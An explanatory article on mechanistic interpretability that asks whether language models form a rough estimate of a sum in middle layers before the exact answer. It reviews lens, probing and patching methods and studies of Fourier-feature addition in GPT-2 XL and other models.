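# Do language models estimate a rough answer before computing the exact one? Evidence from inside the network

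## The question and the tools used to study it

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. They can also do arithmetic. Given "36+59=", a model can continue with "95". The model processes the prompt in a series of steps called layers, often dozens of them, and researchers can record the numbers that each layer produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, have used these recordings to ask whether an answer forms gradually, with a rough estimate in the middle layers and the exact figure near the end.

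A rough answer is information that narrows the answer to a range of nearby values without fixing it. For 36+59, it might be "about 90". Saying that a model "knows" the sum is about 90 before it "knows" the sum is 95 is shorthand for saying that, at some layer, the recorded numbers differ between sums near 90 and sums near 40 but do not yet differ between a sum of 95 and a sum of 94. The last digit alone rules out most sums, but it is not a rough answer because the sums that remain are not close together. Two numbers from 0 to 99 have 199 possible sums, and the 20 that end in 5 are spread from 5 to 195.

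### How the sum passes through a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Before the model runs, software splits the prompt into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a number. Each model splits text differently, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on teaching these ideas to non-experts. If "95" is a single token, the model has to compute the whole answer in one pass through its layers. A model that splits numbers into digits outputs "9" first and then runs again to output "5". The tens digit comes first because people write numbers from left to right, so this order is not evidence of estimation.

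A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 1,600 entries, and 48 layers update it one after another. Each layer has two main components. The first, attention, moves information between token positions. A position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so in "36+59=" the vector at "36" cannot contain anything about 59. The vector at "59" is the first that can contain information about both numbers, and the model predicts the answer from the vector at "=".

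The second component is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights learned in training, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as mainly transforming features and retrieving facts. A reasonable first guess is therefore that attention brings 36 and 59 together and MLPs add them.

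Attention and the MLP never overwrite the vector. They add to it. If h(l) stands for the vector at one position after layer l, then

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

where the MLP works on the vector after attention has made its addition. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The formula leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range. Applying it layer by layer gives

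h(l) = h(0) + everything that attention and the MLPs added in layers 1 to l

so the vector at any depth is the original token's vector plus a pile of additions. After the last layer, an output step called unembedding multiplies the final vector by a matrix that yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total.

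### Why addition suggests refinement

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so its contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In a 48-layer model, h(24) also has the same number of dimensions as h(48), so it can be viewed as a draft of h(48), with each layer correcting the draft. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly links the additive update to information that the model preserves and refines with depth.

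The idea has a name, the iterative inference hypothesis, and a mathematical argument behind it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, take the argument from earlier work on image classifiers. Let L(h) be the loss, the measure of prediction error, that would result from applying the output step to a vector h. Let F(j) be what layer j adds. To a first approximation,

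L(final vector) ≈ L(vector at layer i) + the sum, over the later layers j, of F(j) · ∇L(j)

Here ∇L(j) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest at that layer, and the dot measures how much the two vectors point the same way. Training lowers the left-hand side, which can happen if every F(j) points against the gradient, so that each layer's addition slightly improves the prediction.

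The argument leaves out the higher-order terms, and it describes what training encourages, which may differ from how a particular model computes a sum. It also doesn't specify how a prediction improves. After "36+59=", a layer could reduce the loss by moving toward "about 90", which is close to the answer of 95, but it could also do so by ruling out every token that is not a number or by favoring numbers that end in 5.

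The additive form also does not favor refinement over a division of labor. The output step is linear apart from normalization, so each token's logit is a sum of separate contributions from all the components, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). Suppose that one MLP adds 3 to the logit of every token from 90 to 99, and that another, five layers later, adds 3 to the logit of every number that ends in 5. The token "95" then gets the highest total, 6, although neither MLP computed 95 or needed the other's output. The view of a model as specialized components on distinct pathways is called the circuit hypothesis. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, describes this hypothesis and the iterative inference hypothesis as "non-competing", and one model could show both.

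### Staged computation, parallel computation and sharpening

In staged computation, a network first computes a rough answer, then uses it to compute the exact one. People do this when they add 36 and 59 by rounding 59 up to 60, getting a rough answer of 96, and then subtracting 1 from it.

In parallel computation, the model uses the inputs to work out the rough size and the exact details separately, then combines them. One pathway estimates that the answer is in the nineties, while another adds the last digits, 6 and 9, and keeps the 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the two results together determine the answer. The size estimate can be off by several units, as long as its range still includes the right answer.

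Sharpening is the most modest account. The middle layers have already determined the answer, and later layers raise its probability without computing anything new about it. This could look like estimation. Suppose that at some layer the logit for 95 is half a point above those for 94 and 96, and ignore all other tokens. Softmax gives 95 a probability of 45% and each neighbor 27%, which looks like a guess of "mid-nineties". If later layers only multiply all the logits by six, 95 rises to 91% and each neighbor falls below 5%, although 95 was the top answer throughout. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) uses "sharpening" for the last of four stages it proposes for language models in general, in which the end of the network removes leftover features that add noise to the prediction.

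The accounts make different predictions about which information appears at which depth in the model and about what happens when a researcher changes something inside it.

| Account | Order | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Staged computation | The rough answer appears at an earlier layer than the exact one. | Changing the rough answer disturbs the later computation of the exact details, including the last digit. |
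| Parallel computation | Size and last digit may appear in either order, or together. | Changing the size leaves the last digit alone, so that 95 might turn into 45. Changing the last digit leaves the size alone. |
| Sharpening | Whatever singles out 95 is present as soon as the size is, though at low probability. | There is no separate rough answer to change. Removing the later layers' contribution lowers the model's confidence but leaves 95 in first place. |

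The order in which the rough and exact answers appear is easier to measure than whether one is computed from the other, and it is the main reason people are tempted to read too much into the evidence. Layers run one after another, so two unrelated pathways of different lengths will finish at different depths. If the pathway for the answer's size finishes at layer 15 and the pathway for its last digit finishes at layer 20, a recording will show a rough answer and then an exact one. Staged computation predicts the same result, but here the second pathway made no use of the first. The claim that the rough answer appears earlier is therefore much weaker than the claim that the model computes the exact answer from it.

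An experiment that intervenes on the network can still fail to distinguish the two accounts if it checks only whether the final answer is right. Deleting the size information would prevent the model from reaching 95 under both accounts, because staged computation would lose the input to its later step and parallel computation would lose one of the two inputs it combines. The accounts differ in whether the wrong answer would still end in 5.

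### Reading the middle layers

One way to read a middle layer is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. It takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the model's final output step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

logits at layer l = W · h(l)

with W the unembedding matrix. For 36+59, the result is a ranking of tokens at each depth, in which a researcher can look for "90" or "96" ahead of "95". The logit lens shows which tokens a middle layer's vector would favor if the model stopped there. It cannot show whether later layers use that information, and it can miss information that the middle layer holds in a format unlike the one the output step expects.

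Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens in 2023 to deal with the mismatch of formats. Layers can represent the same feature differently, a problem they call representational drift, so they give each layer its own correction, a matrix A and an offset b, before the output step:

logits at layer l = W · (A · h(l) + b)

Training a tuned lens leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the corrections, so that the prediction at each layer comes as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. The tuned lens shows how much of the final prediction a simple correction can recover from a given layer, but it cannot show that the model itself has computed that much by then. Barez and colleagues warn that a correction trained to match the final output may hide the intermediate steps, which are what we want to study in arithmetic. If a tuned lens gives "95" at layer 20, the layer may still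 have held a rough answer that the correction skipped over.

Lenses deal only in tokens. A probe can look for any quantity a researcher chooses, such as the size of the sum or its last digit. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the basic recipe, which is to train a classifier to predict a property from a model's internal representations. For sums, a researcher would run the model on thousands of additions, save the vector at "=" from one layer, and fit a formula such as

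estimated sum = w · h(l) + b

on some of them, then check it on the rest. An accurate probe shows that the layer contains enough information to recover the quantity. It cannot show that the model uses the quantity, or even that the model has computed it.

That last possibility is a serious one for addition. Suppose a layer has only copied the two inputs to the "=" position, so that one direction in the vector grows with the first number and another with the second. A probe that puts equal weight on both directions will output the correct sum because the probe itself adds the numbers, even though the model has not yet done so. Barez and colleagues draw the general distinction between a property that a representation encodes and one that is merely computable from it. A common safeguard, the control task, tests whether the same kind of probe can also fit random labels. It catches probes flexible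 enough to memorize, but the adding probe would pass because the information it uses is in the vector.

With any of these tools, a researcher can find the onset layer, the first layer at which the tool detects a quantity, and compare the onset layers for the rough and exact answers. An earlier onset for the rough answer does not prove that the model estimates first. A signal that can be off by five in either direction is precise enough to distinguish 95 from 40, but not from 94. So if a single representation of the exact sum becomes clearer from layer to layer, the test for "about 90" will succeed before the test for "95", even if the model never makes a separate estimate. Different tools can also give different onset layers for the same quantity.

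### Changing the middle layers

Two tools test causation by changing the model's internal activations while it runs. Ablation, the blunter one, removes a component's output or one direction in the residual stream, usually by setting it to zero. If this damages the answer, the model relied in some way on what was removed. The model may still have been using the removed part even if the answer doesn't change, because other components may carry the same information or make up for the loss.

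Damaging the network can also give misleading results. Belrose and colleagues describe a direction whose value is large and nearly the same on every input. It carries no information about the input, but later layers may depend on it as a fixed offset, and setting it to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. They therefore prefer mean ablation, which replaces the value with its average over many inputs. For a direction that tracks the size of a sum, mean ablation would replace the size of 36+59 with the size of a typical sum.

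Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations (the numbers at a given layer and position) with activations from a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, say "36+59=", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs a second prompt, say "31+11=", whose answer is 42, and overwrites the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. If the output changes from 42 to 95, the patched activations were sufficient to carry the first answer into the second run. If it changes to 92, they carried the first answer's size but not its last digit.

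To move the size on purpose, the researcher has to patch only part of the vector. Ferrando and colleagues give the formula for a single direction u of length one:

patched vector = h₂ − (h₂ · u)u + (h₁ · u)u

where h₁ comes from the first run and h₂ from the second. The formula takes out the second run's value along u and puts in the first run's value, and everything else in the vector stays as it was.

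Patching shows whether the activations at one place in the model carry a difference between two prompts that affects the output. It cannot show where the model computed that difference, since a vector at layer 30 already includes the results of the 29 layers below it, and it cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, copying activations from a prompt that produces a behavior into one that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient for the behavior, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. A part of the model can pass either test and fail the other.

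Path patching is a finer version that sends the substituted value to only one chosen later component, while the rest of the model continues with the original. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for telling apart two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B adjusts the strength of the effect. Distinguishing staged from parallel computation is a similar problem, with the rough answer in the place of A and whatever produces the last digit in the place of B. A test that separates the two kinds of computation therefore has to follow the rough answer into the components that compute the exact one.

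## Addition in GPT-2 XL: close answers in the middle layers, exact ones later

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct statement of the estimate-then-refine idea in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. From an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, they concluded that "the model first approximates the answer, then refines it". They also proposed a mechanism in which different parts of the network add different waves to the scores of the possible answers, and the sum of these waves peaks at the right answer.

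Each problem in the experiment is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 260, phrased in one of five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". GPT-2 XL has a single token for every number up to 520, so it can output any of these sums in one pass through its layers. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model (continued its training) on 27,400 of these problems, going through the set 50 times. It then correctly answered 99.74% of the 3,420 problems they had held back.

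Zhou and colleagues next applied the logit lens at every layer and scored whether the top-ranked number was exactly right, within 2 of the answer, or within 10. Between layers 20 and 30, the top number is rarely right but often within 10. The within-2 and within-10 scores rise at earlier layers than the exact score. They took this as a sign that the model calculates sums instead of recalling them, because earlier work on the capitals of countries had found that a single MLP supplied the answer in one step.

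Some of the gap between the curves comes from the scoring. A model that always answered 260 would be within 10 on about 8% of the problems and exactly right on 0.4%. A gap would also appear if the layers held a single representation of the exact sum that gradually became clearer.

An estimate within 10 of the answer may not be close enough to use. Suppose a middle layer's estimate for 15+93 is 115, and later layers compute that the sum ends in 8. The nearest number ending in 8 is 118, but the correct answer is 108. The last digit is enough to find the exact answer only if the estimate is off by less than 5. If it is further off, later layers have to correct the estimate as well as compute the last digit.

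### The answer as a sum of waves

Zhou and colleagues also applied the output matrix W separately to what each MLP and each attention component adds, which gives one score for each number from 0 to 520. For 15+93, most MLPs give higher scores to numbers close to 108, which Zhou and colleagues call approximation. They also found scores that rise and fall at regular intervals, which they call classification. For example, the MLP at layer 33 gives higher scores to even numbers, and attention at layer 40 gives higher scores to numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or by 10.

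The Fourier transform separates the two. It rewrites any list of scores as a constant plus a set of waves with different periods. A wave's period is the distance from one peak to the next. Here wave k has a period of 520/k, so the wave for k = 1 rises and falls once over the whole range, k = 52 has a period of 10, and k = 260 has a period of 2. A Fourier feature is a direction in the model's activations along which the value rises and falls in this way as the represented number grows.

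Each wave is a mixture of a cosine and a sine, and the proportions determine where it peaks. A wave of period T that peaks at 108 is

cos(2π(n − 108)/T) = cos(2π·108/T) · cos(2πn/T) + sin(2π·108/T) · sin(2πn/T)

where n is the number being scored. To place the peak, the network has to get the two coefficients right, cos(2π·108/T) and sin(2π·108/T). The table shows the scores that four such waves would give to 108 and to four of its rivals if all the waves had the same strength.

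| Wave | 98 | 107 | 108 | 109 | 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 520 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Period 10 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 1.000 |
| Period 5 | 1.000 | 0.309 | 1.000 | 0.309 | 1.000 |
| Period 2 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 1.000 |
| Total | 3.993 | 1.118 | 4.000 | 1.118 | 3.993 |

The short waves easily rule out 107 and 109, but they cannot distinguish 108 from 98, 118 or any other number ending in 8. Only the wave of period 520 separates these numbers, and it scores 108 just 0.007 higher than 118. To make 108 twenty times as likely as 118 after the softmax, the model would need that wave to be about 410 times as strong.

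So the longest wave cannot approximate the answer alone. Zhou and colleagues count all waves with k below 50 as low-frequency, which covers periods from 10.6 to 520. If all 49 of these waves were equally strong and peaked exactly at 108, their total would be 49 at 108, about 46 at 107 and 109, and about −3 at 98 and 118. Together, the low-frequency waves therefore distinguish 108 well from distant numbers but poorly from its neighbors, while the shorter waves do the opposite.

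The real waves line up only approximately, and errors matter more for the long ones. If the network's coefficients shift a wave by one degree, its peak moves by 1.4 numbers when the period is 520 but only 0.03 when the period is 10. Zhou and colleagues explain the difference by the number of classes the model has to choose from, which is two (even or odd) for a wave of period 2 and 520 for a wave of period 520. The long waves don't need to peak exactly at the answer as long as the short ones separate it from its neighbors. For 15+93, the five strongest waves in the model's final logits add up to a peak at 108.

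*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) suggests a similar reason for storing digits separately, although it is about how models represent numbers in general. Its example is the number 120. If a model stores it as a single quantity, a 1% error can turn it into 121. A 1% error in each separately stored digit would leave all three digits unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues then averaged the waves over all the test problems for the last 15 layers. In both attention and the MLPs, the strongest short waves have periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (A wave of period 2.5 completes two cycles every five numbers so, like a wave of period 5, it depends only on the remainder after division by 5.) Strong long waves appear in the MLPs but not in attention.

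### Removing the long or the short waves

To check that the model uses these waves, Zhou and colleagues built filters that remove some of them. For each output x of an attention or MLP component, the filter finds the closest vector y for which the logits W · y contain none of the unwanted waves, and the model continues with y in place of x. A low-pass filter removes the short waves, and a high-pass filter removes the long ones. The researchers applied the filters across the whole network, to the outputs of attention, the MLPs, or both.

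With no filter, the model gets 99.7% of the test problems right. With the filters, its accuracy is as follows.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (low frequencies) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (high frequencies) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

When only one kind of component is filtered, the largest losses in accuracy fit the proposed division of labor. The model depends heavily on long waves from the MLPs and, to a lesser degree, on short waves from attention. But the two roles overlap considerably. Removing short waves from attention alone lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points, and removing them from the MLPs alone lowers it by less than 2, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. The MLPs evidently supply enough information about remainders to make up for much of what attention loses. Similarly, removing long waves from both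 lowers accuracy by far more than the two separate losses combined. Zhou and colleagues attributed approximation to the MLPs alone in an early version of the paper, but included a contribution from attention in the version for the 2024 NeurIPS conference.

With every short wave removed, the model still gives the exact sum in 27.1% of cases, so the rough answer is sometimes precise enough to identify the sum. The long waves can single out a number when they line up well enough, as the total of 49 against 46 suggests.

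Without long waves from the MLPs, the model's answers are off by 10, 50 or 100. These errors are all multiples of 10, so the last digit is still correct even though the size of the sum is wrong. Without short waves from attention, the errors are all smaller than 6, so the model gets the approximate size right but not the last digit.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a much stricter filter that keeps only one wave, plus the constant. With the period-2 wave, the model's answers were correctly even or odd 99.59% of the time. With the period-520 wave, about 96.5% of the answers were wrong, but they formed a bell curve around the right one.

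### Does the size feed into the last digit?

The paper presents the short waves as a refinement of an initial approximation. This would be staged computation if the layers that produce the short waves used the approximation as an input. The drops in accuracy cannot show that they do, because accuracy would depend on both kinds of wave even if the model computed them in parallel.

The order in which the layers add their waves does not affect the final logits. If the network added its short waves at layer 20 and its long waves at layer 40, the total would still peak at 108. In GPT-2 XL, the two kinds are interleaved. The MLP at layer 33 already favors even numbers, while long waves are strong in the MLPs throughout the last 15 layers. Within each layer, attention, which mostly handles remainders, runs before the MLP, which mostly handles size.

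The close answers appear between layers 20 and 30, but the averages that reveal the waves cover only layers 32 and later. These averages show how the network finishes the sum. They don't show which components produced the earlier approximation.

The mathematics of waves also makes it possible to compute each part on its own. For any two inputs a and b,

cos(2π(a + b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) · cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T) · sin(2πb/T)

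The wave of period T for the sum depends only on the waves of period T for the inputs. A network could use this relationship to work out whether 15+93 is even without any information about the sum's size. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether GPT-2 XL uses this relationship, but the wave representation does not require a rough answer to come first.

Their filter results favor parallel computation. When the rough size was removed, the errors were all multiples of 10, so the last digit was still correct. If the last digit depended on the rough size, it should have been damaged too. The single-wave filter result is even harder to reconcile with staged computation, because the model still gets parity right almost every time after losing every long wave at every layer.

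The filters remove only what the output step would convert into a wave over the numbers. GPT-2 XL's vectors have 1,600 dimensions, and there are 521 numbers to score, so even the strongest filter leaves at least 1,079 dimensions untouched. A rough size could survive there in a format that later layers can use but the output step cannot. The results are evidence against the model using a rough answer in the output format to compute the last digit, but they don't settle whether it uses one in another format.

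Training GPT-2 XL for fifty passes through a set of short additions may have given it a method it did not have before. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small numbers, and suggest that other models may use "a more complicated strategy". Other models may also concentrate the work differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) attributes most of the addition work of one MLP in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons.

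### Where the waves come from

Zhou and colleagues traced the waves to pre-training, the model's original training on text. GPT-2 XL's embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, already contain waves of period 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 across the numbers in order. The researchers then trained a second copy of GPT-2 XL from random weights on the addition problems alone. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its embeddings and layers showed none of these waves. All its answers were within 2 of the right one, and its wrong answers were often off by one, as expected of a model that approximates without computing remainders.

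In that second copy, the MLP at layer 40 alone determines the prediction, so the copy does not seem to refine its answer gradually either. A 48-layer network can therefore learn to get most of these sums exactly right without spreading the last part of the work over many layers.

Pre-trained embeddings made a large difference. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, reached only 54% accuracy when Zhou and colleagues trained it from random weights. They then gave it the pre-trained embeddings, kept those fixed, and trained all the other weights from random values. It reached 100% in each of five runs, and Fourier features appeared in the outputs of most of its layers.

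Later work extended these findings but weakened one of the inferences. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares four of its five authors with the 2024 paper, found the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models of other designs, and in older word embeddings that involve no language model. The peaks appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. To confirm that frequency alone is enough to produce them, the researchers replaced every number in a training set with one drawn at random according to those counts. Models trained on the scrambled text still developed the peaks.

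A peak therefore does not prove that a model can tell remainders apart. Fu and colleagues prove this with an artificial embedding that places each number n on a line at the position

e(n) = A · (n mod 10) + B · ⌊n/10⌋

where n mod 10 is the last digit and ⌊n/10⌋ is the number of complete tens. Take the numbers from 0 to 999, with A = 5. If B is 0.03, numbers with the same last digit cluster tightly and a simple probe can read the digit. If B is 50, the line runs through all ten digits over and over again, and no linear probe can get more than 10.9% right, when guessing would get 10%. The total strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers is the same in both cases. It depends on how far apart the digits are on average, and the spread within each digit can hide that difference from the probe.

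The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several on the same 10 billion tokens of text and tested whether a linear probe could read the last digit from their embeddings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer. It stayed at chance for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, even though the LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10. They conclude that the peaks alone are not reliable evidence that a model has learned about remainders, and they list their own 2024 paper among the studies that made this inference.

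The conclusion still holds for GPT-2 XL. Fu and colleagues also ran the probes on its embeddings, and the probes scored 99.8 for remainders after division by 2, 98.4 for 5 and 99.4 for 10. The filter experiments provide evidence beyond the peaks, because removing the short waves changes the answers as the theory predicts.

The claim that pre-training is crucial needs more qualification. When Fu and colleagues trained new transformers only on addition problems whose numbers and sums fit in single tokens, the result depended on the training algorithm and the random starting point, and a probe could not read remainders from the embeddings. But networks trained on numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, reliably learned waves of period 2, 5 and 10 without seeing ordinary text. They had to, because each output token in these longer problems is the sum of two three-digit blocks,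 plus any carry, with multiples of 1,000 dropped, and the network must compute that remainder. A sum that fits in one token involves no such step. The waves may therefore have been missing from the 2024 experiment as much because its sums were short as because its networks were not pre-trained.

Waves are also common, though not universal, in models that do well at arithmetic. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families and found that all eight share the same 63 strongest frequencies. But in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found that the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B barely show the wave pattern. That model still gets only 0.05% of additions wrong for inputs below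 500, so accurate addition does not require clear waves in the embeddings.

### Errors in other models' answers

Fine-tuning alone cannot explain the waves in GPT-2 XL, because they also occur in models not fine-tuned for the task. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) prompts containing four solved examples, and found short waves with the same periods in the last 15 layers of both models. However, the layer-by-layer scores and the filter results come only from the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, so only that model provides evidence that close answers come before exact ones.

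For other models, Zhou and colleagues examined the mistakes in the final answers. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, and Phi-2's in 73%. Among three models whose internal activations outsiders cannot inspect, the share was 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 87% for Google's PaLM-2. If a model picked wrong answers at random, only about one in ten would be off by a multiple of 10.

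These mistakes resemble those GPT-2 XL makes when its long waves are removed, but they can also have another cause. A model that adds digit by digit and drops a carry would turn 15+97 into 102 instead of 112, an error of exactly 10, without representing the size of the sum. Carries are a major source of errors in longer additions. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that borderline carries and misaligned digits together account for most errors in three models from 2025: 87.9% for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that carrying itself involves a kind of estimate. Qwen3-4B appears to represent the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it, so a little noise near a boundary makes a digit off by one.

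When a language model gets a multiplication wrong, its answer can still be close in size and have partly correct digits. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that wrong products from Qwen3.5-2B are off by 1.1% on average, and that 92.7% of its wrong tens digits have the correct parity (odd or even). The Llama and Gemma models they tested do not show this parity effect.

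## What errors at each layer show: addition in GPT-NeoX-20B and Llama 3 8B

GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 model from EleutherAI, adds fairly well without the fine-tuning that GPT-2 XL needed. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) measured how far the model's predictions were from the correct sum at each of its 44 layers. The error dropped suddenly partway through the network, which they interpret as a sign of a rough answer.

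Baeumel and colleagues used prompts of the form "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". In one set of 500 problems, the numbers and sums go up to 99, and the model gets 97% right. A second set of 500 goes up to 520, which keeps every answer a single token, and the model gets 79% right. The researchers applied the logit lens twice in every layer, after attention and after the MLP. They then took the numbers among the highest-ranked tokens and calculated each one's absolute error, which is its distance from the correct sum.

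For the larger sums, the numbers that rank highly after the MLPs have little to do with the answer until after layer 35, when they begin to approach it. The correct sum moves up the ranking at around layers 35 to 40, then rises sharply at layer 44. For small sums, the correct answer appears as early as layer 26 and settles in first place at around layers 32 to 34.

By contrast, the error in the readings after attention drops at layer 28, and Baeumel and colleagues conclude that by then the model has "a reasonable approximation of the magnitude" of the answer. If so, the estimate comes several layers before the exact sum. Staged computation would produce this order, but parallel computation could too.

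The readings after the MLPs make this interpretation less convincing. An estimate at layer 28 should still be visible after that layer's MLP, unless the MLP cancels it. Yet the readings after the MLPs don't begin to improve for another seven layers. The MLPs may be promoting other tokens over the estimate, or attention may have briefly promoted a number that isn't an estimate.

The error at a middle layer is an average over whichever numbers are among the model's top ten tokens, so it can fall because those numbers have changed. On the larger sums, numbers make up 10% to 40% of the top ten tokens after an MLP at layers 9 to 17 and 30 to 43. The top token is reliably a number only at layer 44.

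The logit lens can also detect information long after the model has started using it. In 98% of the larger sums, the plus sign becomes the top token after attention at layer 37. But the model already uses information about the operator by layer 14. When Baeumel and colleagues replaced attention's output at the last position in that layer alone with its output from the matching subtraction, such as 78 − 62 in place of 78 + 62, the probability of the right answer fell by more than 30%. If the lens can detect the operator 23 layers late, it could also detect the sum late.

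### An operand can look like an estimate

Attention brings the numbers in the problem, among other information, to the end of the prompt. In 49% of the larger sums, the first number is the top token after attention at some layer, and in 45% the second number is. Neither number is among the top predictions after any MLP.

If a layer repeats one operand, its error equals the other operand. For 306+136=442, repeating 306 gives an error of 136. Suppose that every pair of numbers with a sum of at most 520 is equally likely. A layer whose top prediction was always 1 would have an average error of about 346. The average would be 173 if the layer repeated one of the two operands at random, and about 86 if it always repeated the larger one. The average error could therefore fall by half or more when attention starts to bring in operands, without the model estimating anything.

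This possibility still needs checking, and the timing gives it only mixed support. For addition, the layers at which an operand ranks highest average about 21, well before the drop at layer 28. The match is closer for subtraction, where the error after attention drops at layers 23 and 26, and the layers at which the first number ranks highest average 26.3. The first number in a subtraction is often not far from the answer. For example, in 442−136=306, it is off by 136.

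One could check whether the drop remains after removing every layer 28 reading that equals an operand. Another check would be to keep the first number fixed and vary the second, as in 306+36=342, 306+136=442 and 306+206=512. An estimate would rise with the sum, while a repeated first operand would stay at 306.

Baeumel and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL without fine-tuning. It gets 8% of the small sums right and none of the larger ones, but its top-ranked numbers still move toward the correct sum in the middle and later layers, then move away near the end. A model's top-ranked numbers can evidently approach the right size even when the model never reaches the answer.

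### Why a falling average is weak evidence

Average error can be misleading even when no layer repeats an operand. For example, three hypothetical models might make different kinds of mistakes on a set of problems whose answers are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 520.

| Model | Exactly right | Within 10 | Within 50 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always off by 40 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40 |
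| Exact 77% of the time, otherwise a random number | 77% | 78% | 81% | 40 |
| Off by exactly 100 on 40% of sums, otherwise exact | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40 |

Two random numbers from 0 to 520 differ by 174 on average, so the model that guesses at random 23% of the time has an average error of 40. All three models therefore have the same average error, but only the one that is always off by 40 is estimating the answer. The model that guesses at random has either the exact answer or no information about it. The one that is sometimes off by 100 always gets the last two digits right and makes mistakes only in the hundreds digit.

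The same problem affects a curve of average error across layers. Suppose the answer to each sum changes from a random number to the exact answer at a single layer, but that layer differs from sum to sum. If 10% of the sums are exact at one layer, 40% at a later layer and 77% at a still later one, the average error falls from 156 to 104 to 40. The curve slopes down smoothly even though no sum passes through a rough answer.

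Accuracy within 10 has a different flaw. It also counts exact answers, so it can never be lower than exact accuracy, or reach a given level at a later layer than exact accuracy does. In GPT-2 XL, the within-10 curve therefore had to rise before the exact curve or together with it. The useful figure is the share of answers that are within 10 but wrong, compared with the roughly 4% that random numbers would produce. That share still depends on the cutoff, so the model that is always off by 40 scores zero, although all its answers are estimates.

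A better approach is to plot every signed error (the layer's number minus the correct sum) and compare the shape of the distribution across layers.

| What happens in the network | Errors at a middle layer | Change over later layers |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate becomes more precise | A single hump around zero | The hump narrows |
| Each sum jumps to its answer | A spike at zero above a low, wide spread | The spike grows and the spread shrinks |
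| The model settles each digit separately | Spikes at multiples of 10 or 100 if the last digit is settled | The spikes disappear as the other digits settle |
| Attention repeats an operand | Each error is the other operand with a minus sign | The errors vanish when the operand drops out of the ranking |

A model that settled its leading digits first would be harder to recognize, because its errors would also be small. For a sum of 442, its middle layers would rank the numbers from 440 to 449 highest. A true estimate that was off by a few units would land on 438 or 439 about as often as on 445 or 446. Telling the two apart requires sorting the errors by the last digit of the correct answer, which a plain histogram ignores. Following single sums from layer to layer would also help, because jumps in individual sums can look like steady progress when pooled.

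An average-error curve is stronger evidence when a known algorithm predicts its exact shape, as in some regression experiments, but these studies of addition had no such prediction to compare with.

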